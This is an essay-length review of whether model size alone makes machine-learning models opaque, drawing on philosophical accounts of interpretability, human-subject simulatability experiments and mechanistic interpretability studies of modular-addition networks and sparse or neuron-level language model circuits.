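*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model "decomposable" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model meets a stricter standard, "simulatable", if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A naive Bayes classifier with a million word weights is decomposable, but it is not simulatable for an input that uses most of them. Lipton suggests that linear models with very many features, deep trees and unwieldy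 lists of rules could be less transparent than fairly compact neural networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly warns that reading components one by one works only up to a point, and that linear models with hundreds of features and complex interactions are no longer very interpretable.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli calls a model "tractable" if a computer can run it, "intelligible" if an expert can inspect it part by part, and "fathomable" if a person can take it in all at once. Simple linear regression has all three properties. Long lists of rules are intelligible but not fathomable, and deep networks are only tractable. Zerilli holds that a large linear model is hard to follow only because of practical human limits such as working memory. A neural network has a different kind of opacity, because its inputs interact in too many ways for anyone to separate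 their effects.

Søgaard rejects this distinction, arguing that linearity is a poor test of intelligibility. The rule that outputs "confident" or "not confident" is nonlinear but easy to understand, so a model doesn't have to be linear to be intelligible. But Zerilli already classifies some nonlinear models as intelligible, including long rule lists and some large tree-based models. Søgaard instead needs to refute the view that linearity is enough to keep a large model intelligible.

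Søgaard also argues that networks are no harder to inspect than trees, because a network can generally be translated into a tree. If every network is unintelligible, then every tree should be too, and Søgaard thinks that only size can resolve this paradox. But translation can make a model much larger, so the existence of a translation does not show that the two versions are equally easy to inspect. A tree that gave each of the zigzag network's 1,024 pieces its own branch would need 1,023 split rules, compared with the network's 61 weights and constants.

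Whether the irregular classifier is opaque depends on which reading of "in general" applies. It is intelligible in that an expert can explain its output for any one short review by adding up a few weights, however large its vocabulary. But it is not fathomable, because the expert probably cannot account for its behaviour across all reviews. Similarly, a supermarket customer can see from the receipt how the total was reached, even though nobody knows the price of all 50,000 products in the shop.

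In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines what lets people grasp a model's behaviour as a whole, and finds that linear models and trees differ. Changing one input has the same effect everywhere in a linear model, so an expert who knows the model's behaviour at one point can infer it elsewhere. An expert can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another, and so has to grasp how the tree divides up all the possible inputs. Extra parameters should therefore make a tree harder to understand to a greater degree than they do a naive Bayes classifier, although Søgaard treats the two models as parallel cases.

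Räz agrees with Søgaard that size matters, but describes its effect as gradual. Interpretability falls as a linear model gains inputs or a tree gains splits, and there may be a point beyond which people can't understand the model at all. But a small tree can be easy to understand even if the data have thousands of features, because an expert can ignore every feature that the tree doesn't test. Interpretability therefore depends on how many features the model uses, not how many it receives. For the same reason, the interpretability of a linear model often depends on how few of its weights differ from zero, as *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes.

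Lipton also warns that weights which look meaningful can be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Räz replies that this is about whether the model is a good guide to the world, not whether people understand the model. The problem is also smaller in naive Bayes, which calculates each feature's weight from only that feature and the class, so adding other features doesn't change the weight.

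### Redundant parameters and the smallest equivalent model

Søgaard could reply that the majority classifier only looks large, because one shared weight could replace its million parameters. A decision tree can also be larger than it needs to be. Suppose a tree has two split rules and three leaves, or final outputs. It outputs 1 for anything red, 1 for any box that isn't red, and 0 for everything else. Replacing the leaf for red objects with a rule about how heavy the object is, with both branches ending in 1, changes no output. Neither does adding a million such rules there. An expert who sees that every branch below "red" ends in 1 can ignore all the added rules.

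If the padded tree counts as large, it is transparent despite its size, and so is another counterexample to the claim that size alone is enough to make a model opaque. A defender of the claim could avoid this by measuring a model's size as the number of parameters in the smallest model that gives the same output for every input. By that measure, the padded tree is still only as large as a tree with two split rules.

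The size of the smallest model that computes a given function depends on what kinds of model are allowed. For example, a counting procedure, naive Bayes and a decision tree can all compute the majority of 1,001 yes-or-no features. The counting procedure needs one threshold, while naive Bayes, in its usual form, stores 2,003 numbers. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time cannot settle the outcome until it has found 501 yeses or 501 noes, so every path through it has at least 501 tests and the tree needs at least 2⁵⁰¹ leaves, a number with 151 digits.

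The proposal also creates a problem for the small-model hypothesis. Someone could scatter the redundant rules so that an expert could not easily see that they are redundant. The padded tree might then be opaque to anyone who inspected it, yet count as a small model because its smallest equivalent would still have two rules. Søgaard could let the expert inspect the smallest equivalent instead, but inference-opacity concerns what experts can say when they inspect the model itself. Counting the actual number of parameters would avoid this problem, but the same measure would have to apply to the sufficiency claim, which obvious padding would then refute.

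### Large models that are easy to trace

Some models, such as the balanced tree twenty levels deep, are large without any redundancy but need very little computation for each output. Lipton notes that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf, and suggests judging a model's total size separately from the computation needed for one prediction.

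A lookup table for twenty yes/no features has 1,048,576 entries, one for each possible input, but an expert can find any output in one step. An n-gram language model similarly uses stored counts from its training text to predict the next word from the few words before it. If "sat" came next in 40 of the 100 places where "the cat" appeared, a simple version gives "sat" a probability of 40 per cent. Such a model can store billions of counts, but an expert needs only a few of them to explain a prediction.

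A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the class of the most similar one. A doctor could explain its diagnosis by pointing to the past patient whose record was closest. *The Price of Interpretability* includes case-based reasoning, a closely related method, among the methods people consider interpretable. Storing more patients does not lengthen the explanation, but adding more measurements for each patient does, because similarity may then depend on thousands of small differences, and the argument from memory limits applies again.

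A lookup table has no further mechanism to explain once someone has said "the table contains a 1 here." Why the entry is 1 is a question about how the training data produced it, which is a matter of training-opacity. Someone might still object that citing the entry reports the output without explaining it, and this objection is stronger if an explanation "in general" has to cover all inputs. If the million entries follow no pattern, the shortest description of the table is a full copy of it, and on that reading the table is opaque.

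### Counting assumptions instead of parameters

In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato proposes a measure that fits the majority classifier better than parameter count does. A model's "epistemic complexity" is the length of the shortest statement of all the assumptions needed to reproduce its predictions, and a shorter statement makes the model more interpretable. People don't have to follow every step from input to output for a model to be interpretable. Many scientific theories need millions of computer operations to produce results, but a few equations determine those results.

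A measure of this kind has to restrict language, because otherwise a suitable new word could make any model simple. "The network outputs 'cat' if the image has high cat-ness" is also one sentence, if "cat-ness" means whatever the network's last layer computes. Scorzato rules this out by requiring the statement to define its terms through things people can measure. Cat-ness fails this test because a change to an image that no human can see may change the network's output from a near-certain "cat" to a near-certain "dog". The majority rule passes as long as people can measure its features, since it uses only those features and counting.

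The measure does not match inference-opacity exactly. Scorzato leaves out the coefficients of logistic regression, a common linear classifier, because the fitting method determines them uniquely. By the same reasoning, he would leave out all the probabilities in a naive Bayes classifier, since anyone can recompute them by counting. But counting requires the training data, and Scorzato acknowledges in a footnote that the data usually take more space to state than the parameters. For deep networks, he includes the starting weights and the training data because small details of training can affect the result, but Søgaard would assign those details to training-opacity.

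There is also no general method for finding the shortest statement of a model or proving that a given statement is the shortest. An expert can show that a model with a million weights is simple by finding a one-sentence rule behind them, but failing to find such a rule doesn't prove that none exists.

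## Experiments with people reading small and large models

Søgaard's argument that size makes models opaque depends on what people can follow and keep in mind, which researchers can measure. They usually show people a model, or an explanation of its outputs, and ask them to predict what it will do. They call the ability to make these predictions simulatability. This use of the term is looser than Lipton's, because a person may predict an output without going through every calculation.

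*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested people on artificial time series, with explanations that marked which parts of each series mattered to the output. People predicted less accurately when the marks were moderately wrong, but larger errors made little further difference. Even fully correct marks did not ensure accurate predictions. The experiment did not vary model size.

The main experiments on size date from the 2010s. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled studies with people are hard to scale, and recent work often replaces the human readers with language models. Those studies don't help assess inference-opacity, which is about human experts.

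### Computing, predicting and explaining

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. A reader of this model might be able to do three things:

- compute one output by hand, by multiplying and adding;
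- predict a change, for instance that a second bathroom would raise the price by $350,000;
- give a general reason, for instance that the model prices apartments by floor space and bathrooms and ignores everything else.

Inference-opacity concerns the general reason for a model's output. Beisbart's example of the super-scientist Susan shows that someone can compute an output without knowing this reason. Computing the output is also not always necessary, since an expert who knows that a classifier takes a majority vote can explain its output without adding up a million contributions. Predicting how the output would change is closer to explaining it, because a good reason should indicate what would have made the output different. But people can learn to predict a model from examples without knowing how it works.

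Most experiments test computing and predicting, because researchers can mark the answers right or wrong. Their results therefore bear on inference-opacity only indirectly.

### Working through trees, regressions and networks

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online for *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, all with at least a high-school education. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on artificial data with two, three or five features. The tree appeared as a flow chart, and the other two models appeared as worksheets with a blank for the result of each multiplication and sum.

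People first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for one input. They then had to give the output for a slightly different input. They could still see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Someone who guessed had a 50% chance of being right on each question.

| Model | Computed the output correctly | Predicted the output after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
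| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 54 per cent for the network is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Of the 556 people who computed the network's output correctly, 219 then gave a wrong answer for the changed input.

Slack and colleagues measured size by the number of operations a computer performs to produce one output, counting comparisons and memory look-ups as well as arithmetic. As this number rose, people took longer, and their accuracy clearly fell for trees but not for the other two models. However, the number of operations can change while the number of parameters stays the same. In one of the paper's trees, an input that reaches its output five levels down takes 17 operations, and an input that goes ten levels down takes 32. The result is evidence that long computations are hard to follow, but it does not show whether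 a large tree with short paths is hard to follow too.

The networks in the study were tiny. Slack and colleagues print one of them in full, with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and 25 weights and constants. For any whole-number inputs between −250 and 250, it follows a very simple rule, outputting "yes" if *a* is zero or more and "no" if *a* is negative. When *a* is negative, one hidden unit produces a positive number, which the next layer multiplies by negative weights, so the result falls short of the 4.78 needed for a "yes". When *a* is positive, that unit produces zero. A unit in the next layer then outputs at least 4.09, which the last step doubles to well over 4.78.

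The follow-up question for this network changed *a* from −85 to −89. Anyone who had noticed the rule would have known at once that the answer was still "no", but people could do every sum on the worksheet correctly without noticing it. An expert can find the rule by looking at the signs and sizes of the weights, so this network is not a small opaque model, even though laypeople did badly on networks like it.

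### Two features or eight

To isolate the effect of size, an experiment has to vary the number of parameters while keeping the outputs the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came close to this with two linear models that predicted apartment prices. One used only the number of bathrooms and the floor space, and the other used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For the ordinary apartments in the test, both models predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its inputs and outputs.

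The first experiment had 1,250 lay participants, about a fifth of them in a comparison group without a model. The rest saw a model's predictions for ten apartments and then guessed its predictions for new ones. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than even people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, gave the same result.

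A model with three visible numbers, counting the fixed amount, was easier to predict than one with nine. This is good evidence that extra parameters can make a model harder to use even when its outputs barely change. The particular features may also have affected the result, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the larger model lowered the price for each additional room, which may have confused people. An expert can read each weight in a linear model separately, so nine numbers do not make it opaque to them.

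The experiments also tested whether people would correct the model when it was badly wrong. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom no matter how few bedrooms an apartment has, so they overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The number of features had no strong effect.

In a third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in a fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, but it essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

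These results on mistakes are more about people's attention than the model's opacity. A person may know exactly how the model calculated a price and still not notice that the apartment is unusual.

### Longer rule sets

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the models were sets of if-then rules about what food or medicine to give to aliens. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for a calm alien. The researchers chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

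Participants saw sets of two, five or ten rules and had to name an output, check a suggested one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a suggestion was correct. Each extra rule added about a second to the time people took, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (the medical one, according to the paper's table). Each new concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. Repeating the same terms in more rules made little difference.

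None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, people made more mistakes when answering questions about a change than when naming an output, and they took 14 to 21 seconds longer.

The experiments did not compare the effects of intermediate concepts and size quite fairly. According to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the same experiments, people needed every new concept to find the answer. The facts about the alien, however, appeared three times each whether the set had two rules or ten, so people could probably skim many of the extra rules. This could explain why intermediate concepts seemed to matter more than size, so the results are not clear evidence against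 Søgaard's view that reliance on internal variables does not make a model opaque.

Unexpectedly, people were about 8 to 13 seconds slower when a rule used a new shorthand name for a combination of conditions than when it spelled out the conditions in full, even though the name was defined in front of them on a separate line. Søgaard, by contrast, treats hidden variables as a convenient shorthand, like mass in physics.

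### Decision trees, students and experts

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople, but *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) also tested people who knew data mining. Of its 69 respondents, 52 completed every task, including 19 data-mining experts and 26 students. The trees sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish, and had between 3 and 11 leaves.

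The depth of the answer in the tree mattered most. People took longer and found the questions harder when the answer was deeper. Extra leaves had a similar but weaker effect, and neither depth nor the number of leaves had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. When the answer was near the top, the rest of the tree hardly mattered. This fits the point that a balanced tree with a million rules can still be easy to trace for any one input.

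The tasks differed in how much of the tree people had to understand. To classify an animal, they followed one path, and 98 per cent of their answers were correct. Accuracy dropped to 88 per cent when they had to say which of an animal's attributes would need to change to put it in a different class. It was lowest, at 73 per cent, when they had to look through the whole tree to find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird's inability to fly.

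Piltaver and colleagues found that the number of leaves mattered more in this search than in the other tasks. If "in general" means across all inputs, this is their most relevant result for inference-opacity, because the question was about a whole class of animals. It suggests that size hinders understanding a whole model more than it hinders tracing one output. But the evidence is thin, because the task had only eight questions about four trees.

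Experts did better than students, especially on the harder tasks. They correctly answered 96 per cent of the questions about changing an animal's class, compared with 83 per cent for students. On questions about unusual properties, experts scored 89 per cent and students 64 per cent. Failures by laypeople are therefore weak evidence that a model is inference-opaque. Their successes are stronger evidence that it is not, since an expert can presumably do whatever an untrained person can.

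Readers have not always found larger models harder to understand. Allahyari and Lavesson surveyed 50 students, who compared pairs of trees and rule sets. Greater complexity went with lower understandability in at least one of the two datasets. Lage and colleagues cite the survey among several studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as finding that understandability falls as complexity rises. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the results may have differed between the datasets. The survey recorded only the students' opinions and did not test whether they could use the models.

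Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations of a recommendation system instead of the system's size. They found that people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how the system worked. A shorter explanation may be quicker to read but leave out what someone needs to give a general reason for a system's output.

### A threshold or a gradual decline

If size alone is enough to make a model opaque, then every model above some size must be opaque. The experiments mostly show understanding declining gradually as models grow. People took about a second longer for each extra rule about aliens, and they rated decision trees as steadily harder to understand as the number of leaves grew. Across 11 trees, Piltaver and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the number of leaves and the average difficulty rating, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

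Two studies found hints of a threshold. Piltaver and colleagues report that accuracy stayed constant for questions that people answered within about ten seconds, and fell for questions that took longer. This is a threshold in answering time, which depends on the task as well as the tree. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. But no tree or regression in the study needed that many operations, so the failures may have come from the type of model rather than the number of operations.

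None of these studies tested models close to the size Søgaard has in mind. The largest had 11 leaves, ten rules, nine visible numbers or a few dozen weights, depending on the study. Slack and colleagues dropped a dataset with ten features because pilot participants took too long, and Piltaver and colleagues kept their trees small enough for the text to be legible. A trend across trees with 3 to 11 leaves is weak evidence about a tree with a million leaves.

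Even if people slow down only gradually as models grow, a deadline can still create a threshold size above which they can't finish. Some participants took more than half an hour to work through one of Slack and colleagues' networks. Whether that is what Søgaard calls a "reasonable amount of time" depends on whether the reader is an online worker earning $3.50 or a research group with a year to study it. The experiments can measure how long people take, but the time limit has to be chosen on other grounds.

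### Model type and presentation

Size alone probably does not explain the differences between types of model, although no experiment here compares types with the same number of parameters. In Slack and colleagues' study, people did better on trees overall, even though the largest logistic regression had only six numbers and one path through a tree in the paper passes about ten split rules. Checking whether a number is above a cut-off is easier than multiplying decimals, and showing the trees as flow charts may also have helped.

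*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several ways of presenting a classifier. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. The last task is unusual because it requires people to consider a model's behaviour across all inputs. The results favoured decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes.

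The clearest comparison of models of equal size comes from Piltaver and colleagues, who asked people to compare decision trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one was much easier to understand than the other. They rated a diagram of a tree 2.31 points easier to understand than a plain-text version with exactly the same parameters. They rated a tree with 4 leaves an average of 1.92 points easier than one with 10.

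## Neural networks that were explained without being made smaller

The models in those experiments had at most a few dozen weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what procedure a trained network carries out, study much larger ones. They look for a pattern in the trained weights that a person can state, like the one-sentence rule behind the majority classifier in the thought experiment. If experts can explain even one large network this way, size alone is not enough to make a model opaque.

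### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. The main network used a modulus of 113. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, scores each possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, it got almost all the others right.

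The network that Nanda and colleagues describe has about 227,000 parameters, calculated from the dimensions they give. Reading them all at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about eight days. Søgaard considers 50,000 parameters clearly too many for a network to be transparent, so this one is large by that standard. It has about 18 times as many parameters as there are possible inputs, so a plain table of answers would be smaller.

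Researchers already knew what the network was supposed to compute, but to explain this particular network they had to find out how its weights produce the sum. The explanation "It outputs 2 because 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock" would be true of any network that passed the test, including one that had memorized every answer.

They found that it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock with 12 positions, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. It then combines them according to two rules from school trigonometry:

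- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°, which is the position of 2. The network scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The score is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side.

On a single circle with 113 positions, neighbouring numbers would be only about 3° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart. For inputs *a* and *b*, the score of a possible answer *c* is approximately a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where *k* is one of those five spacings. If each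 term had a weight of 1, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the five terms explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the network's 512 hidden units (also called neurons), 433 closely followed a formula based on a single circle. Replacing those 433 with their formulas raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3 per cent and did not change its accuracy. Removing any one of the five spacings from the scores made the network clearly worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent.

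The explanation depends on the values of the weights. Early in training, the same network got its training pairs right by memorizing them and usually failed on the others. It already had 227,000 parameters, but it did not yet use the five spacings, so the trigonometric formula would not have explained its outputs.

### A second algorithm, and corrections to both

Nanda and colleagues did not find close-fitting formulas for 79 hidden units. They also did not explain how the hidden layer as a whole turns its inputs into the cosine and sine of the sum. Later researchers looked for other ways a network might do this.

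*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the procedure above the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 5 and 9 on a clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling this angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 1, at 30°, and doubling that gives 60° again. Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in.

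The Pizza fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is therefore the same as that of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. One network with a modulus of 59 got 33 per cent of answers right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91 per cent when they kept three. On each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Some of their other networks used more complicated procedures instead.

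In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that both earlier papers left the hidden layer unexplained. Zhong and colleagues had established what the layer does by running it on every possible input, which Yip and colleagues say provides no understanding of how it works. They show that the layer approximates an area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each hidden unit. If *w* is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the area is

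∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running over a full turn. This is the score that the network needs, apart from a factor that depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Each hidden unit supplies the height of the curve at one value of φ.

The rectangles differ from the true area by 3 to 5 per cent on average. But when Yip and colleagues used their explanation to calculate an upper limit on the error from the weights, without trying every input, the limit was 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the circle. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out. The explanation also requires each hidden unit to write to the same circle it reads from. They trained 151 networks from different random starts, and only 100 met this requirement in every hidden unit.

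In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later examined supposed Clock and Pizza networks, including trained ones that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the hidden layers of both types add the two points on the circle, as the Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already proposed a single abstract algorithm for both types, which combines partial information from different circles to narrow down the answer.

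An explanation can therefore pass many checks and still be wrong about one step. Researchers still accept the 2023 explanation's account of the circles and the final scoring, but they have revised its account of what happens between them. Someone relying on the original version would still have predicted the network's answers correctly.

### When extra units make a network easier to explain

The most complete account so far is of a simpler network with a modulus of 23, for which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer what they call a "full mechanistic interpretation" in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. The network has 512 hidden units, each with 23 incoming and 23 outgoing weights, for a total of 23,552. Each set of 23 weights follows a cosine wave almost exactly, so an expert can replace it with the wave's height, frequency and phase (its starting point). In every unit,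 the outgoing wave's phase is twice the incoming wave's, and the heights are nearly the same across units.

Each unit gives a noisy signal about the sum. Because the units' phases are spread evenly around the circle, the noise cancels when the network adds up their outputs, much as individual errors do in a majority vote. He et al. report that these patterns appear for any modulus, as long as the network has enough hidden units and trains properly.

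A wider network should match its short explanation more closely than a narrow one does, because noise cancels out better among many units than among a few, and many thin rectangles fit a curve better than a few wide ones. This counts against the idea that more parameters mean more opacity, since the wider network has more weights.

Researchers have made progress on training-opacity here too. For a simplified version of training, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies compete within each unit and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the waves to statistical patterns in the training data.

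Whether the network with 227,000 parameters is transparent depends on what "upon inspection" permits. Nobody could have found the circles by reading the weights in order. Nanda and colleagues used software to break the weights down into waves, altered parts of the network to see what changed, and report that the work took "significant amounts of manual effort". If experts may use such methods, they can explain in general why the network gives its answers, apart from some details of the hidden layer. The network was just as large before anyone had explained it, but the lack of an explanation did not make it inference-opaque, because inference-opacity requires that experts be unable to explain how a network works.

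### Language models with most weights set to zero

Modular addition has a neat mathematical structure, and researchers understood the task before they looked at the network. But a language model has to do thousands of things that nobody can write as a formula. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such models easier to explain by reducing the number of connections between their parts (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

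The researchers trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number they kept, from all the weights at the start to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each hidden unit could then exchange information with only a few other parts of the model.

To measure how easy a model was to explain, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which it had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model had to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task well enough alone. They froze every part outside the circuit at its average value and counted the nonzero weights that remained.

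The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One hidden unit detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Removing only the few parts in such circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks.

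Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It does this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. An explanation that predicts an unexpected error is better evidence of understanding than one that only fits the cases used to find it.

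### Count and density

Gao and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights separately.

| What changed | Circuits | Prediction of code |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total | Smaller | Worse |
| Same number of nonzero weights, larger total | Smaller | Better |

The first comparison cannot show whether the number of connections or their density matters, because removing connections reduces both. The second is more informative because Gao and colleagues widened the model while keeping the number of connections the same, which left fewer connections per unit. The wider model was both more capable and easier to explain.

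Size cannot explain this improvement. While the circuits shrank, the model grew if zeros count as parameters, and stayed the same size if they are excluded as redundant, like the extra rules in the padded tree. Its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down exactly, increased because recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 20 bits among a million weights and 24 among 16 million. Density therefore seems to matter more than the number of weights here, at least for circuit size.

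*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) supports this. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". The researchers counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule also worked reliably on new text.

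| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of code, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model of short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of short stories, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Dense general model with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in whether training forced weights to zero. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed the test. A weight that passed has a description of when it matters, but that description doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

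None of these sparse models is both large and transparent. Gao and colleagues fully interpreted circuits for a few simple tasks, choosing circuits that looked simple, and each took about one researcher-day. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and other parts the researchers left out of their account have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. They have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

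### Single neurons in ordinary large networks

Most networks in use are dense, and for years many researchers thought their individual neurons were impossible to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

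*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) was an early test of whether scale helps or hurts interpretability. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and chose which new image they thought would do the same. Across nine models, the study found no effect of model size on interpretability. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which was almost a decade old.

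InceptionV1 is also a main example in Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). When researchers first studied the model, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds up, it directly shows that a network can become more readable without becoming smaller. Cammarata attributes the earlier confusion to flaws in the architecture and weak tools, not to superposition.

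Language models provide similar evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's circuits as compactly with neurons as with the specially trained tools that many had used instead. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in a model with eight billion parameters is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. Its effect on the output explains the connection, because in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

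These readings have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons they selected by apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the task.

But an expert who can read any single neuron may still be unable to explain the network, because it has so many neurons. In Zerilli's terms, the network might be intelligible part by part without being fathomable as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), suggests that this problem grows with size. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 per cent in the smallest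 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore require a much longer explanation even if its neurons are just as clear.

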